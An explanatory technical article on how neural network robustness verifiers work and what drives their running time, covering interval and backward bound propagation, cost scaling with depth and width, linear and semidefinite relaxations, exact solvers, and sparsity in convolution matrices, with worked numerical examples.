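# Comparing the running times of neural network verifiers: network size, sparse convolutions and fair measurement

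## What a verifier computes and what is being timed

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network has a stated property for every input in a region. Most of the research concerns image classifiers. A change too small for a person to notice can switch a classifier's output for a picture of a car from "car" to "bird", and there are too many possible changes to rule this out by testing. In *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*, Müller, Serre and colleagues (2021) calculate that a small colour image with 3,072 pixel values has 3^3072 versions if each value can stay the same or move one brightness step up or down. A verifier avoids testing each version separately by calculating with the whole region at once.

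Verification times vary enormously. Müller and colleagues' verifier, GPUPoly, proves the robustness of a 34-layer network with about a million neurons in roughly 34.5 milliseconds on a graphics processor (GPU). *CNN-Cert* (Boopathy, Weng and colleagues, 2019) reports an average of 5,492 seconds, about an hour and a half, for its verifier on a seven-layer network. The two programs ran on different hardware and also did different jobs.

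### The robustness question

Take an image x₀ and a network f that gives a score to each class, and let c be the class with the highest score on x₀. Choose a radius ε and a norm, which is a way of measuring the size of a change. The local robustness question is then:

for every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε, and for every other class t, is f_c(x) − f_t(x) > 0?

The ℓ∞ norm, the most common choice, measures the size of a change by the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, and the ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes over all pixels.

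The difference between two scores is a weighted sum of the network's outputs, so a verifier can treat it as one more layer. The verifier then only has to compute a lower bound on that difference over the region. If the bound is above zero, no image within ε changes the class from c to t.

### Relaxing a ReLU

The networks being verified alternate affine and activation layers. In an affine layer, each neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values plus a constant. An activation layer then applies a fixed function to each neuron's value separately, most often the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). Without activations, the network would be a single affine function, and a short formula would give its minimum and maximum over a region.

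Suppose a verifier already knows that the input z of some ReLU lies between l and u. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU passes z through unchanged. If u ≤ 0, it outputs zero. Both cases are linear and cost no precision. The trouble comes from an unstable neuron, one with l < 0 < u, where the function bends inside the interval. The usual remedy is a relaxation, a pair of straight lines that enclose the function:

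α·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l), with any slope α between 0 and 1.

The upper line runs from (l, 0) to (u, u). The slope of the lower line, α, can be chosen. DeepPoly (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019, *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*) and the equivalent method CROWN set α to 0 if −l ≥ u and to 1 otherwise. A later variant, α-CROWN, searches for good slopes by gradient descent. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) describes Luna, a C++ implementation in which every step of that search repeats the full bound calculation, so the number of steps directly affects the running time.

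Both lines depend on l and u, so a verifier has to bound the inputs of the hidden ReLUs before it can relax them and then bound the output. Tighter intermediate bounds also preserve more precision, because a narrower interval leaves a smaller gap between the lines and sometimes establishes that a neuron is stable.

### Two ways to bound a small network

Interval bound propagation computes lower and upper bounds for each neuron, layer by layer. To get the upper bound of a weighted sum, it uses the upper bound of each input with a positive weight and the lower bound of each input with a negative weight. For the lower bound, it does the opposite. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) describes the method as the fastest and least precise in the bound-propagation family.

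Backward bound propagation, also called backsubstitution, works with formulas instead of numbers until the last step. It starts from the expression for the neuron being bounded and replaces each earlier neuron with one of its two enclosing lines. For an upper bound, it uses the upper line where the neuron's coefficient is positive and the lower line where it is negative. It repeats this layer by layer until only the network's inputs remain, then substitutes the inputs' bounds to get a number.

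A network with two inputs, two hidden ReLU neurons and one output is small enough to do by hand. The numbers here come from an example by Zhang, Song and Sun (2022), in *QEBVerif*. The inputs satisfy 0.4 ≤ x₁ ≤ 0.8 and 0.2 ≤ x₂ ≤ 0.6, an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.2 around the point (0.6, 0.4). The network computes

- z₁ = 1.2x₁ − 0.2x₂
- z₂ = −0.7x₁ + 0.8x₂
- y = 0.3·ReLU(z₁) + 0.7·ReLU(z₂)

We first compute bounds using intervals. The smallest value of z₁ is 1.2 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.36 and the largest is 1.2 × 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.92. The same method gives a range of −0.4 to 0.2 for z₂. After the ReLUs, the two intervals are [0.36, 0.92] and [0, 0.2], so y lies between 0.3 × 0.36 = 0.108 and 0.3 × 0.92 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.416.

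Backward bound propagation begins with the same intermediate bounds, which are exact here because the hidden neurons read the inputs directly. The first neuron is stable, so ReLU(z₁) = z₁. The second is unstable, with l = −0.4 and u = 0.2. Its upper line is (z₂ + 0.4)/3, and since −l is larger than u its lower line is 0. For the upper bound, substitution gives

y ≤ 0.3z₁ + 0.7(z₂ + 0.4)/3 ≈ 0.197x₁ + 0.127x₂ + 0.093.

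Both coefficients are positive, so the maximum is at x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.6, where the right-hand side is about 0.327. For the lower bound, y ≥ 0.3z₁ = 0.36x₁ − 0.06x₂, which is at least 0.108.

| Method | Lower bound on y | Upper bound on y |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bound propagation | 0.108 | 0.416 |
| Backward bound propagation | 0.108 | 0.327 |
| True range | 0.123 | 0.276 |

The interval method loses precision because it treats the two hidden neurons as independent, although they share their inputs. Its figure of 0.416 requires both z₁ = 0.92, which happens only at x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.2, and z₂ = 0.2, which happens only at x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = 0.6, so no single input can produce both values. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018) call this the dependency problem in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* and show it on a toy aircraft controller whose steering angle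 has to stay below 20. Plain intervals put the angle in [0, 22], which is too wide to prove that it does, while formulas in terms of the inputs give [6, 16].

The backward method gives a tighter answer but takes more arithmetic. Once the hidden neurons have their bounds, the interval method needs two multiplications for each bound on y. The backward method needs about eight: two to apply the slopes of the lines, four to pass through the first layer's weights and two to insert the input values. The difference is larger in a deeper network, because every hidden neuron past the first layer may need its own backward pass to compute its intermediate bounds.

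Some verifiers save that work by taking the intermediate bounds from intervals and running a single backward pass from the output. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) used intervals for some of the intermediate bounds in order to split a network across two GPUs. On a benchmark network labelled 256×2, where the substitution affected no ReLU, the output bounds matched those of the ordinary method to within rounding error. On the 256×4 network the lower bounds were off by as much as 5.64, and on the 256×6 network by as much as 792. These bounds were all still valid, but a bound that loose is unlikely to prove anything. Two programs called CROWN may differ in this choice, so a running time for "CROWN" needs a note on where the intermediate bounds came from.

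The evidence that backward bounds are tighter comes mostly from observing trained networks, not from a theorem. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) point out that there are only a few pairs of relaxations for which we can prove that one is always at least as tight as the other. In their small example, which uses a different lower line, backsubstitution gives a ReLU's output a lower bound of −1, although a ReLU is never negative and intervals would have given 0. But the pattern is clear over whole test sets. They plotted the share of images that each method could certify as ε grew, for eight combinations of dataset, network and training. CROWN had the largest area under the curve in all eight, and intervals had the smallest.

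### Convolutions as matrices

In practice, verifiers handle a whole layer of neurons at a time. The coefficients of all the formulas form a coefficient matrix, and each step back through an affine layer multiplies it by that layer's weight matrix. Image networks mostly use convolutional layers, in which a small filter slides across the image and computes a weighted sum of the patch beneath it. A weighted sum is linear, so a convolution can also be written as a matrix, with a row for each output neuron and a column for each input neuron. For example, a filter with weights a, b and c sliding along five inputs gives the rows (a, b, c, 0, 0), (0, a, b, c, 0) and (0, 0, a, b, c). On a real image the patch covers a tiny part of the input, so nearly all of each row is zero. A verifier that accepts only fully connected layers can still process the network in this form, but it performs a great many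 multiplications by zero.

### Incomplete and complete verifiers

Suppose the property to prove in the worked example is that y stays below 0.35. Intervals give an upper bound of 0.416, which is too loose to prove it, but backward bounds give 0.327, which is tight enough. If the limit is lowered to 0.30, the property is still true, because y never exceeds 0.276, but backward bounds can no longer prove it and the verifier returns "unknown". A verifier that can return "unknown" is called incomplete. It never certifies a false property (rounding errors aside), but it leaves some true ones unproved.

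Given enough time, a complete verifier settles every question. Here it could treat the two states of the unstable neuron separately. Where z₂ ≤ 0, y equals 0.3z₁ and cannot exceed 0.276. Where z₂ ≥ 0, y equals −0.13x₁ + 0.5x₂ and cannot exceed 0.248. Both bounds are below 0.30, which completes the proof. With k unstable neurons, there can be as many as 2^k cases. Practical tools use branch and bound to avoid checking most of them.

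There is good reason to think that no method avoids this growth on every network, because finding an input that violates a property of a ReLU network is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves NP-complete problems quickly in all cases. Katz and colleagues published the result in 2017 along with their verifier Reluplex. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found gaps in the proof and repaired them. Their argument also shows that the hard part is choosing which ReLUs are on and which are off. Once those choices are fixed, the remaining problem is a linear program, which computers can solve in polynomial time. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that verification is coNP-hard (the counterpart for proving that no violation exists) even with one hidden layer and a single output.

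These results describe the worst case, so they don't predict how long a particular image will take to verify. They do explain why a complete verifier normally runs under a time limit, and why its time on one question is a poor guide to its time on the next. Whether a verifier is complete is also a weak guide to its usefulness. *E-Globe* (2026) presents a verifier that is formally incomplete but settles nearly all the instances in its tests by tightening both upper and lower bounds on the worst-case margin.

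### Three tasks reported as "runtime"

The smallest task that anyone times is a single decision about one image at one ε, which the verifier answers with proved, refuted or unknown. GPUPoly's 34.5 milliseconds is a time for one such decision. Even these decisions can differ in scope, since a verifier may compare the correct class with one chosen class or with all the others. The extra classes add less time than one might expect because they share the same intermediate bounds.

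The certified radius is the largest perturbation size for which the verifier has proved that the answer cannot change. Finding it takes more work than deciding a single ε, because the usual method is bisection. The verifier tries some ε, raises it after a success, lowers it after a failure, and keeps halving the gap. Narrowing the gap from 0.1 to 0.0001 takes ten decisions. The verifier can reuse little from one decision to the next because, as Boopathy and colleagues explain, all the intermediate bounds change with ε. They report 5,492 seconds alongside a certified radius, and they ran on a CPU. That is about 160,000 times GPUPoly's figure, but the ratio reflects differences in task, hardware and network as well as in the programs.

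The certified radius depends on the verifier, and a faster search that stops at a smaller radius proves a weaker result. For a two-layer network with 20 neurons per layer, CNN-Cert certified an average ℓ∞ radius of 0.0371, while Reluplex, which is complete, found the smallest change that alters the network's answer to be 0.0830.

The third task is to verify a whole test set, usually to find the share of images the verifier can certify at a given ε. Jovanović and colleagues did this at 100 values of ε for each network, so every method made 100 decisions per image. On a GPU, programs process images in batches, so the average time per image can be much shorter than the wait for an answer. If 1,000 images take 10 seconds in batches of 100, the average is 10 milliseconds per image, but each batch takes a second. The average also spreads the start-up overhead (loading the network, compiling code)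 over 1,000 images, whereas the time for a single decision would include all of it.

Complete verifiers also batch the subproblems of a single question. The library that Vorobyov and Ilyushin built on can bound hundreds of thousands of subproblems in one GPU pass. In early runs, their multi-GPU version seemed to have a 27-fold advantage over the single-GPU one. This was because two settings, active in only one mode, enlarged batches automatically and pruned subproblems during the run, so the two versions had processed different workloads.

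## Estimating the cost from depth and width

A verifier based on bound propagation spends most of its time multiplying matrices, so counting multiplications gives a rough estimate of its running time. The usual unit is the multiply-add, one multiplication whose result is added to a running sum. In a fully connected network with m hidden layers of N neurons each, each layer has about N² weights. A forward pass, which computes the network's output for one image, uses each weight once, so it takes about m·N² multiply-adds.

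Interval bound propagation takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, because each weight contributes once to an upper bound and once to a lower bound. *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2019) gives the same estimate and reports that the intervals can become too loose to use, especially in very deep networks.

### Why backward bounds cost m²·N³

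Two algorithms from 2018 are the standard examples of backward bound propagation. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, introduced Fast-Lin. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, generalised it to CROWN. To bound the neurons of layer k, both algorithms do the following:

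1. Start with the layer's weight matrix, which expresses its neurons in terms of the ReLU outputs of layer k − 1.
2. Replace each ReLU with one of its two enclosing lines. This multiplies every entry of the matrix by a slope, which takes about N² multiplications.
3. Multiply the result by the weight matrix of layer k − 1. The product has N² entries and each is a sum of N terms, so this step takes N³ multiply-adds.
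4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the network's inputs remain, then read off the bounds. For an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around x₀, the upper bound is the formula's value at x₀ plus ε times the sum of the absolute coefficients.

Step 2 needs the bounds of every earlier layer, so the verifier works from the front of the network to the back and runs the whole procedure for each layer. The first hidden layer reads the inputs directly and needs no matrix product. The second needs one, the third needs two, and the last needs m − 1. The total is

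0 + 1 + 2 + … + (m − 1) = m(m − 1)/2 products,

or roughly m²·N³/2 multiply-adds. Both Zhang and colleagues and Müller and colleagues give the cost as O(m²·N³), a notation that ignores constant factors such as the half.

The constant factor does matter when comparing Fast-Lin with CROWN. Fast-Lin encloses an unstable ReLU between parallel lines, both with slope u/(u − l), so it uses the same coefficient matrix for the upper and lower bounds. CROWN chooses the slope of the lower line separately, so it needs two matrices and twice as many products. Zhang and colleagues timed both on one processor core, using a four-layer and a seven-layer network with 1,024 neurons per layer. CROWN took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long as Fast-Lin, and its certified radii were 19% to 26% larger.

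Their timings also support the assumption that the matrix products dominate. Replacing ReLU with a smooth activation such as tanh makes step 2 more complicated but does not change step 3. This added 28% to 40% to the running time on a network with three layers of 1,024 neurons, but only 16% to 25% on one with six layers of 2,048.

### A worked count

For example, a network with 784 inputs (the pixels of a 28 × 28 image), six hidden layers of 500 neurons and ten outputs needs 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 matrix products for its intermediate bounds. Five of these products are the last step of a backward pass and multiply a 500 × 500 matrix by the first layer's 500 × 784 matrix, at 196 million multiply-adds each. The other ten multiply two 500 × 500 matrices, at 125 million each. Together, the 15 products take 2.23 billion multiply-adds for either the lower or the upper bounds, about 1,350 times as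 many as a forward pass. The final pass from the ten outputs adds only 16 million, because its coefficient matrix has ten rows instead of 500.

Doubling the width and doubling the depth both bring the network to 6,000 hidden neurons, but at different costs:

| Hidden layers | Matrix products | Multiply-adds, one side of the intermediate bounds | Multiply-adds, forward pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 500 | 15 | 2.23 billion | 1.65 million |
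| 6 of 1,000 | 15 | 13.92 billion | 5.79 million |
| 12 of 500 | 66 | 9.03 billion | 3.15 million |

Doubling the width increases the work more than doubling the depth does, by a factor of 6.2 compared with 4.0. The formula gives 8 for width and 4 for depth. The factor for width is below 8 because the number of inputs stays at 784 when the width doubles.

Which of two networks of the same size takes longer to verify depends on whether size is measured in neurons or weights. If they have the same number of neurons, mN, the wider one takes longer, because m²·N³ = (mN)²·N. If they have the same number of weights, about mN², the deeper, narrower one takes longer, because m²·N³ = (mN²)²/N.

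Weng and colleagues published single-core times that can be used to check the estimate. The table lists their ℓ2 times for Fast-Lin alongside a count made as above. They include the output layer when counting layers, so a "three-layer" network has two hidden layers. The networks with 784 inputs classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, and those with 3,072 inputs classify small colour photographs from CIFAR-10.

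| Inputs | Hidden layers | Counted multiply-adds | Measured time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | 2 of 1,024 | 0.82 billion | 0.91 s |
| 784 | 3 of 1,024 | 2.72 billion | 2.37 s |
| 3,072 | 6 of 1,024 | 26.8 billion | 16.9 s |
| 3,072 | 4 of 2,048 | 64.4 billion | 36.8 s |
| 3,072 | 5 of 2,048 | 103.1 billion | 60.2 s |

The count ranks the networks correctly and predicts the ratios between their running times to within a factor of two. For the two largest networks, it predicts a ratio of 1.60, and the measured ratio is 1.64. It cannot predict the times in seconds, partly because each measured time covers a bisection search with several decisions. It also misses some of the variation. On the largest network, the ℓ∞ search took 37.0 seconds instead of 60.2, although the matrices were the same size.

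### Memory

A coefficient matrix between two layers of N neurons has N² entries. Depth hardly affects peak memory use, since the verifier can discard each matrix once it has computed the next. *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Lyu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) therefore gives CROWN's memory cost as the largest product of two layer sizes. In the worked example, that is 500 × 784 = 392,000 entries, or 1.6 megabytes at four bytes each.

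Convolutional layers have far more neurons. A layer that produces 32 channels of 32 × 32 values has 32,768 of them, so a full matrix between two such layers has over a billion entries, and storing it takes 4.3 gigabytes for one side of the bounds. Lyu and colleagues found that CROWN used more than 12 gigabytes to verify a single CIFAR-10 image on a small four-layer convolutional network. According to Müller and colleagues, standard GPU implementations run out of memory on networks of about 170,000 neurons. Most of the matrix entries are zeros that a verifier can avoid storing, as the next section explains. The rows of the matrix are independent, so a program can also save memory by bounding a few hundred neurons at a time, though this doesn't reduce the arithmetic.

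### Taking the intermediate bounds from intervals

Nearly all the work in the example goes into the intermediate bounds. The hybrid from the previous section, CROWN-IBP, avoids that work by using intervals to get these bounds. Its single backward pass starts with one row per output, so with c outputs it takes about c·m·N² multiply-adds. The pass needs to compute only the lower bound, which halves that number (*Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, 2019).

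For the example network, the hybrid takes about 20 million multiply-adds, 3.3 million for the intervals and 16 million for the backward pass. Full CROWN needs both lower and upper intermediate bounds and takes 4.5 billion, more than 200 times as many. The hybrid's work also grows more slowly with network size. Doubling the depth roughly doubles it, and doubling the width multiplies it by about 3.5.

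The hybrid saves computation but uses looser relaxations. In the two-neuron example of the previous section, the output y had an upper bound of 0.416 from intervals and 0.327 from backward propagation, and a lower bound of 0.108 from both. Suppose y feeds another ReLU, whose input is y − 0.35. Backward propagation shows that this input is at most −0.023, so the ReLU is stable and outputs zero. Intervals only show that it is at most 0.066, so the hybrid has to treat the ReLU as unstable and use the upper line. Its backward pass then gives an upper bound of 0.047 on the ReLU's output, which is tighter than the 0.066 from intervals alone but looser than the exact answer of zero.

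In a deeper network these errors feed into one another, which would explain why the errors that Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured grew with depth.

Lyu and colleagues offer a compromise, a relaxed version of CROWN that goes back a fixed number of layers and then substitutes linear formulas it has already computed for the layer it has reached. If it goes back only one layer each time, the number of matrix products grows in proportion to the depth instead of its square, so the example network needs five products instead of 15.

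More arithmetic doesn't always give a tighter bound. On networks trained to have good interval bounds, CROWN often gives looser bounds than interval propagation. Lyu and colleagues traced this to CROWN's usual choice of lines and proved that, with a suitable choice, CROWN is always at least as tight as interval propagation. The amount of arithmetic a verifier does is therefore a poor guide to its precision unless one also knows how the network was trained and which lines the verifier uses.

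### Linear programs

Backward propagation uses only one lower line for each unstable ReLU. A linear program, which optimises a linear quantity subject to linear inequalities, can impose both ReLU(z) ≥ 0 and ReLU(z) ≥ z and find the worst case over all the neurons together. The resulting bound is usually tighter, but computing it requires a general-purpose solver.

Weng and colleagues measured the difference on an MNIST network with one hidden layer of 1,024 neurons. For the ℓ∞ norm, the linear program certified an average radius of 0.0339 in 20.8 seconds, and Fast-Lin certified 0.0308 in 0.156 seconds. The linear program took 133 times as long to certify a radius 10% larger. Across all their experiments, the fast methods were 33 to 14,000 times faster, and the linear programs became computationally infeasible above about 4,000 neurons.

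The tightest version solves separate programs for the lower and upper bounds of each hidden neuron. The worked example would need 5,000 programs, two for each of the 2,500 neurons beyond the first hidden layer. Weng and colleagues could not run this version on any of their larger networks.

### Semidefinite and polynomial relaxations

Linear relaxations treat each ReLU separately. A semidefinite program (SDP) also tracks products of pairs of neurons, so it can represent cases where two neurons cannot both reach their extremes. For n neurons, the pairs form an n × n matrix, and solving for it takes time roughly proportional to n³. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes such methods as computationally impractical above about 10,000 neurons, even with the best solvers and hardware acceleration.

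Backward propagation is also cubic in the width, so the exponent alone does not explain the gap. Part of the reason is that an SDP solver repeats time-consuming matrix operations many times before it converges, whereas backward propagation computes a fixed number of matrix products once.

Polynomial relaxations generalise the idea. Three conditions describe y = ReLU(z) exactly: y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0. The verifier proves a bound by combining these conditions with polynomial multipliers, which it finds by solving an SDP. Higher-degree multipliers can give tighter bounds but make the SDP larger. For n variables and relaxation order d, the SDP has on the order of n^(2d) equality constraints.

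Each layer of a network is connected only to the layers next to it, so a solver can split the problem into p overlapping groups of at most ρ variables. This reduces the number of constraints to about p·ρ^(2d). Extra layers add groups, while extra width enlarges each group, so one would again expect width to increase the running time more than depth does.

Newton and Papachristodoulou (2022), in *Sparse Polynomial Optimisation for Neural Network Verification*, tested depth and width separately on networks with random weights. To test depth, they fixed the width at two and then eight neurons per layer, and added layers until the solver needed more than 1,000 seconds on a four-core processor. To test width, they fixed the depth at 100 layers and added neurons to each. In the 100-layer ReLU test, the version of their method that ignored the layered structure exceeded the time limit after two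 neurons per layer. The version that used this structure could handle wider layers within the limit, and also scaled better than DeepSDP, an earlier semidefinite verifier. Raising the degree of the multipliers gave almost exact bounds on a small network, but with eight neurons per ReLU layer the running time grew quickly.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. In 2025 Chiu and colleagues reported 73 seconds per image on a convolutional network with about 65,000 neurons. Comparing this time with the earlier one does not give a like-for-like speed-up, because the networks and methods both differ. The new method avoids the large SDP by using semidefinite theory to derive a better linear bound. This adds one parameter per layer to ordinary backward propagation, whereas a full SDP adds n². The benefit is specific to ℓ2 perturbations. Ordinary bound propagation encloses the ℓ2 ball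 in a box whose corners are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, or about 55 times for 3,072 inputs. The new method proved 63.5% of the test images robust, compared with 2.5% for α-CROWN.

*Verifying Properties of Binary Neural Networks Using Sparse Polynomial Optimization* (Yang, Đurašinović and colleagues, 2024) gives times that separate width from depth more clearly. Its networks have weights of −1, 0 or 1 and neurons that output −1 or 1. On networks with 1,000 inputs, two hidden layers and ten nonzero weights per neuron, the solver took 13 seconds at a width of 100, 244 seconds at 200 and 1,203 seconds at 300. The time grew slightly faster than the fourth power of the width.

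The effect of depth was less consistent. At a width of 100, going from two hidden layers to four raised the time from 13 to 328 seconds, a larger increase than doubling the width caused. But when every weight was nonzero and the network had 500 inputs, the same change raised the time only from 795 to 1,341 seconds. A likely reason is that the solver can exploit the missing connections in a shallow network but gradually loses that advantage as layers are added. Each size has only one reported time, so the exact ratios are uncertain.

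### Exact methods

Complete verifiers have no useful polynomial estimate, since the number of cases can double with each unstable neuron. Weng and colleagues note that Reluplex can take a few hours to answer a single question about a network with 300 hidden neurons. They also proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an ℓ1 radius within a factor of about ln n of the true one on every ReLU network with n neurons. Fast methods can still come close on particular networks.

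An exact solver can still be fast on easy questions. Yang and colleagues ran a linear program, their semidefinite relaxation and an exact solver on the same 100 MNIST images and binary network, which had two hidden layers of 500 neurons. Each cell below gives the number of images proved robust and the average time per image. The exact solver had a limit of 600 seconds.

| Largest pixel change (brightness steps out of 255) | Linear program | Semidefinite relaxation | Exact solver |
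|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 83, 0.01 s | 91, 3.6 s | 95, 0.04 s |
| 0.5 | 31, 0.02 s | 60, 6.7 s | 94, 1.2 s |
| 1.0 | 1, 0.03 s | 21, 10.8 s | 50, 252 s |
| 1.5 | 0, 0.06 s | 6, 38.3 s | 12, 428 s |

For the smallest perturbation, the exact solver was about 90 times faster than the semidefinite relaxation and proved more images robust. For the largest perturbation, it was 11 times slower, and most of its runs ended without an answer. The exact solver's running time changed about 10,000-fold while the network's depth and width stayed the same, so an estimate based only on depth and width would not have reflected this change.

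## Skipping the zeros in a convolution matrix

The estimate of m²·N³ multiply-adds assumes that every neuron takes input from every neuron in the previous layer. In a convolutional layer, each neuron takes input from only a small patch, so most of the products in the estimate have a factor of zero. A verifier can skip those products and still get the same bounds. The saving depends on how many zeros remain as the verifier propagates the coefficient matrix back through the network.

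### Counting the zeros

Take a 3 × 3 image with pixels x₁ to x₉, numbered row by row, and a 2 × 2 filter with weights a and b in its top row and c and d in its bottom row. The filter fits on the image in four positions, so the layer has four outputs and its matrix has four rows:

| Output | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | x₅ | x₆ | x₇ | x₈ | x₉ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | a | b | 0 | c | d | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
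| Top right | 0 | a | b | 0 | c | d | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | a | b | 0 | c | d | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | a | b | 0 | c | d |

Of the 36 entries, 16 are nonzero. The matrix is also repetitive, since every row contains the same four weights.

The share of zeros is much larger in a real network. Boopathy and colleagues tested CNN-Cert on MNIST networks with 3 × 3 filters and five filters per layer. The filters never extend past the edge of the image, so each layer is two pixels narrower than the one before. The first layer turns a 28 × 28 image into five 26 × 26 grids, or 3,380 neurons, and the second produces five 24 × 24 grids, or 2,880 neurons. The same layer sizes appear in the instructions for the code that Boopathy and colleagues released.

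A neuron in the second layer takes input from a 3 × 3 patch of each of the five grids, so its row has 45 nonzero entries. The whole matrix has 2,880 × 3,380 = 9,734,400 entries, of which 2,880 × 45 = 129,600 (1.3%) are nonzero. These nonzero entries contain only 225 different weights, 45 for each filter.

For filters of width k on a layer of width r, the share of matrix entries that are nonzero is (k/r)², here (3/26)². The number of filters doesn't change this share, because each filter uses every channel (the grid of values that one filter of the previous layer produced), so the zeros come only from positions outside the patch.

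Skipping the zeros also eases the memory problem described in the previous section. With 3 × 3 filters, each row of the 4.3-gigabyte matrix in that example has at most 288 nonzero entries, so storing only the matrix's nonzero entries takes about 38 megabytes.

### Fill-in

The coefficient matrix starts out as sparse as the layer's own weight matrix, but it gains nonzero entries with every step back. A neuron that takes input from a 3 × 3 patch of the previous layer depends on a 5 × 5 patch of the layer before that, because the neurons at the edge of the first patch take input from one pixel further out. The patch a neuron depends on is called its receptive field. With 3 × 3 filters that move one pixel at a time, the receptive field is 2i + 1 pixels wide after i steps. The resulting growth in the share of nonzero entries is called fill-in.

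The table follows the last layer of an MNIST network with seven such convolutional layers. Its final column gives the factor by which skipping every multiplication by zero reduces the number of multiply-adds in the next step's matrix product.

| Steps back | Receptive field | Grid at that layer | Nonzero share | Saving in the next product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 3 | 16 × 16 | 3.5% | 1,024 times |
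| 2 | 5 × 5 | 18 × 18 | 7.7% | 576 times |
| 3 | 7 × 7 | 20 × 20 | 12.3% | 439 times |
| 4 | 9 × 9 | 22 × 22 | 16.7% | 382 times |
| 5 | 11 × 11 | 24 × 24 | 21.0% | 358 times |
| 6 | 13 × 13 | 26 × 26 | 25.0% | 348 times |
| 7 | 15 × 15 | 28 × 28 | 28.7% | none left |

The coefficient matrix is about 29% full when it reaches the input. Skipping zeros helps most in the early steps, but it still helps a lot in the later ones because the weight matrix in each product is unaffected by fill-in and remains sparse.

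Skipping the zeros in the coefficient matrix reduces the work by a factor of 28 in the first product of the table and 4 in the last. Skipping those in the weight matrix reduces it by a factor of 36 in the first product and 87 in the last. A program that skips zeros in only one of the two matrices would therefore save more work by skipping those in the weight matrix, at least in a network like this one.

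The matrix fills in faster when layers move the filter more than one pixel at a time. If a layer moves it s pixels, a distance known as the stride, going back through that layer turns a receptive field of width w into one of width (w − 1)s + k. With 3 × 3 filters and a stride of 2, the widths after one, two and three layers are 3, 7 and 15. Reaching a width of 15 with a stride of 1 takes seven layers.

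Many networks also pad the image with a border of zeros so that the grid doesn't shrink. Neurons near the edge then have part of their receptive field outside the image, where there is nothing to store. With seven padded layers, the matrix is on average about 22% full at the input.

The effects of other kinds of layer follow from the formulas that Boopathy and colleagues derive for them. Batch normalisation rescales each value separately, so it causes no fill-in. Max pooling, which keeps the largest value in a small window, widens the receptive field as a filter would. A residual connection adds a layer's input to the output of a later layer. This adds one coefficient to each row of the matrix, usually at a position that the two convolutions in between have already filled.

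A fully connected layer removes the sparsity at once, because each of its neurons depends on the whole previous layer. Many image classifiers end with one. If it has only ten outputs, losing the sparsity adds little to the total running time, because the final backward pass has only ten rows. A wide fully connected layer in the middle of a network would add much more.

### Other things called sparse

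Papers on verification use "sparse" for several different properties, and the savings from one don't carry over to another. The zeros in a convolution matrix are structural, meaning that their positions follow from the filter size, stride and padding, so a program can compute those positions before loading any weights or images.

Pruning also produces zeros, by removing the least important weights from a trained network. These zeros usually have no regular pattern, and backward propagation quickly replaces them with nonzero entries. Suppose pruning leaves a random 10% of the weights in two layers of 500 neurons. Each entry in the product of their matrices is a sum of 500 terms, and each term is nonzero with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The chance that all 500 terms are zero is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, so about 99.3% of the coefficient matrix is nonzero after one product. The matrix for a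 convolution fills in more slowly because its nonzero entries are next to one another and the patches of neighbouring neurons overlap.

The relaxation also adds zeros. A ReLU whose input is never positive within the region always outputs zero, so both of its lines have slope zero and its column in the coefficient matrix becomes all zeros. An unstable ReLU can also have a lower line of slope zero. The number of these zeros depends on the image and on ε, so it isn't fixed in advance, and a saving measured on one set of images may not hold for another.

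Sparse dual variables arise in verifiers based on linear programs. A solver can assign each constraint a multiplier, called a dual variable, that measures how strongly the constraint limits the answer. A constraint that doesn't limit the answer has a multiplier of zero. If most multipliers are zero, only a few constraints determine the bound, but this is known only after the solver finds the solution. The number of zero multipliers doesn't indicate how many zeros the network's matrices contain.

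In the polynomial methods of the previous section, "sparse" refers to which variables occur together in a constraint. A fully connected network with no zero weights can be sparse in this sense, because neurons in distant layers never share a constraint.

### Storing only the nonzero entries

The most general way to skip zeros is to store only the nonzero entries and their positions. A common format, compressed sparse row, uses three lists. The first holds the nonzero values, row by row. The second holds the column number of each value. The third holds the position where each row begins in the other two lists, plus a final entry to mark the end.

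For the 4 × 9 matrix above, the lists are:

- values: a, b, c, d, a, b, c, d, a, b, c, d, a, b, c, d
- columns: 1, 2, 4, 5, 2, 3, 5, 6, 4, 5, 7, 8, 5, 6, 8, 9
- row starts: 1, 5, 9, 13, 17

That makes 37 numbers, one more than the full matrix has. The format saves space only if fewer than about half of the entries are nonzero. In the second-layer matrix of the MNIST network, the fraction is well below half. Storing the full matrix at four bytes per number takes 38.9 megabytes. The sparse format takes about 1 megabyte, half of it for column numbers.

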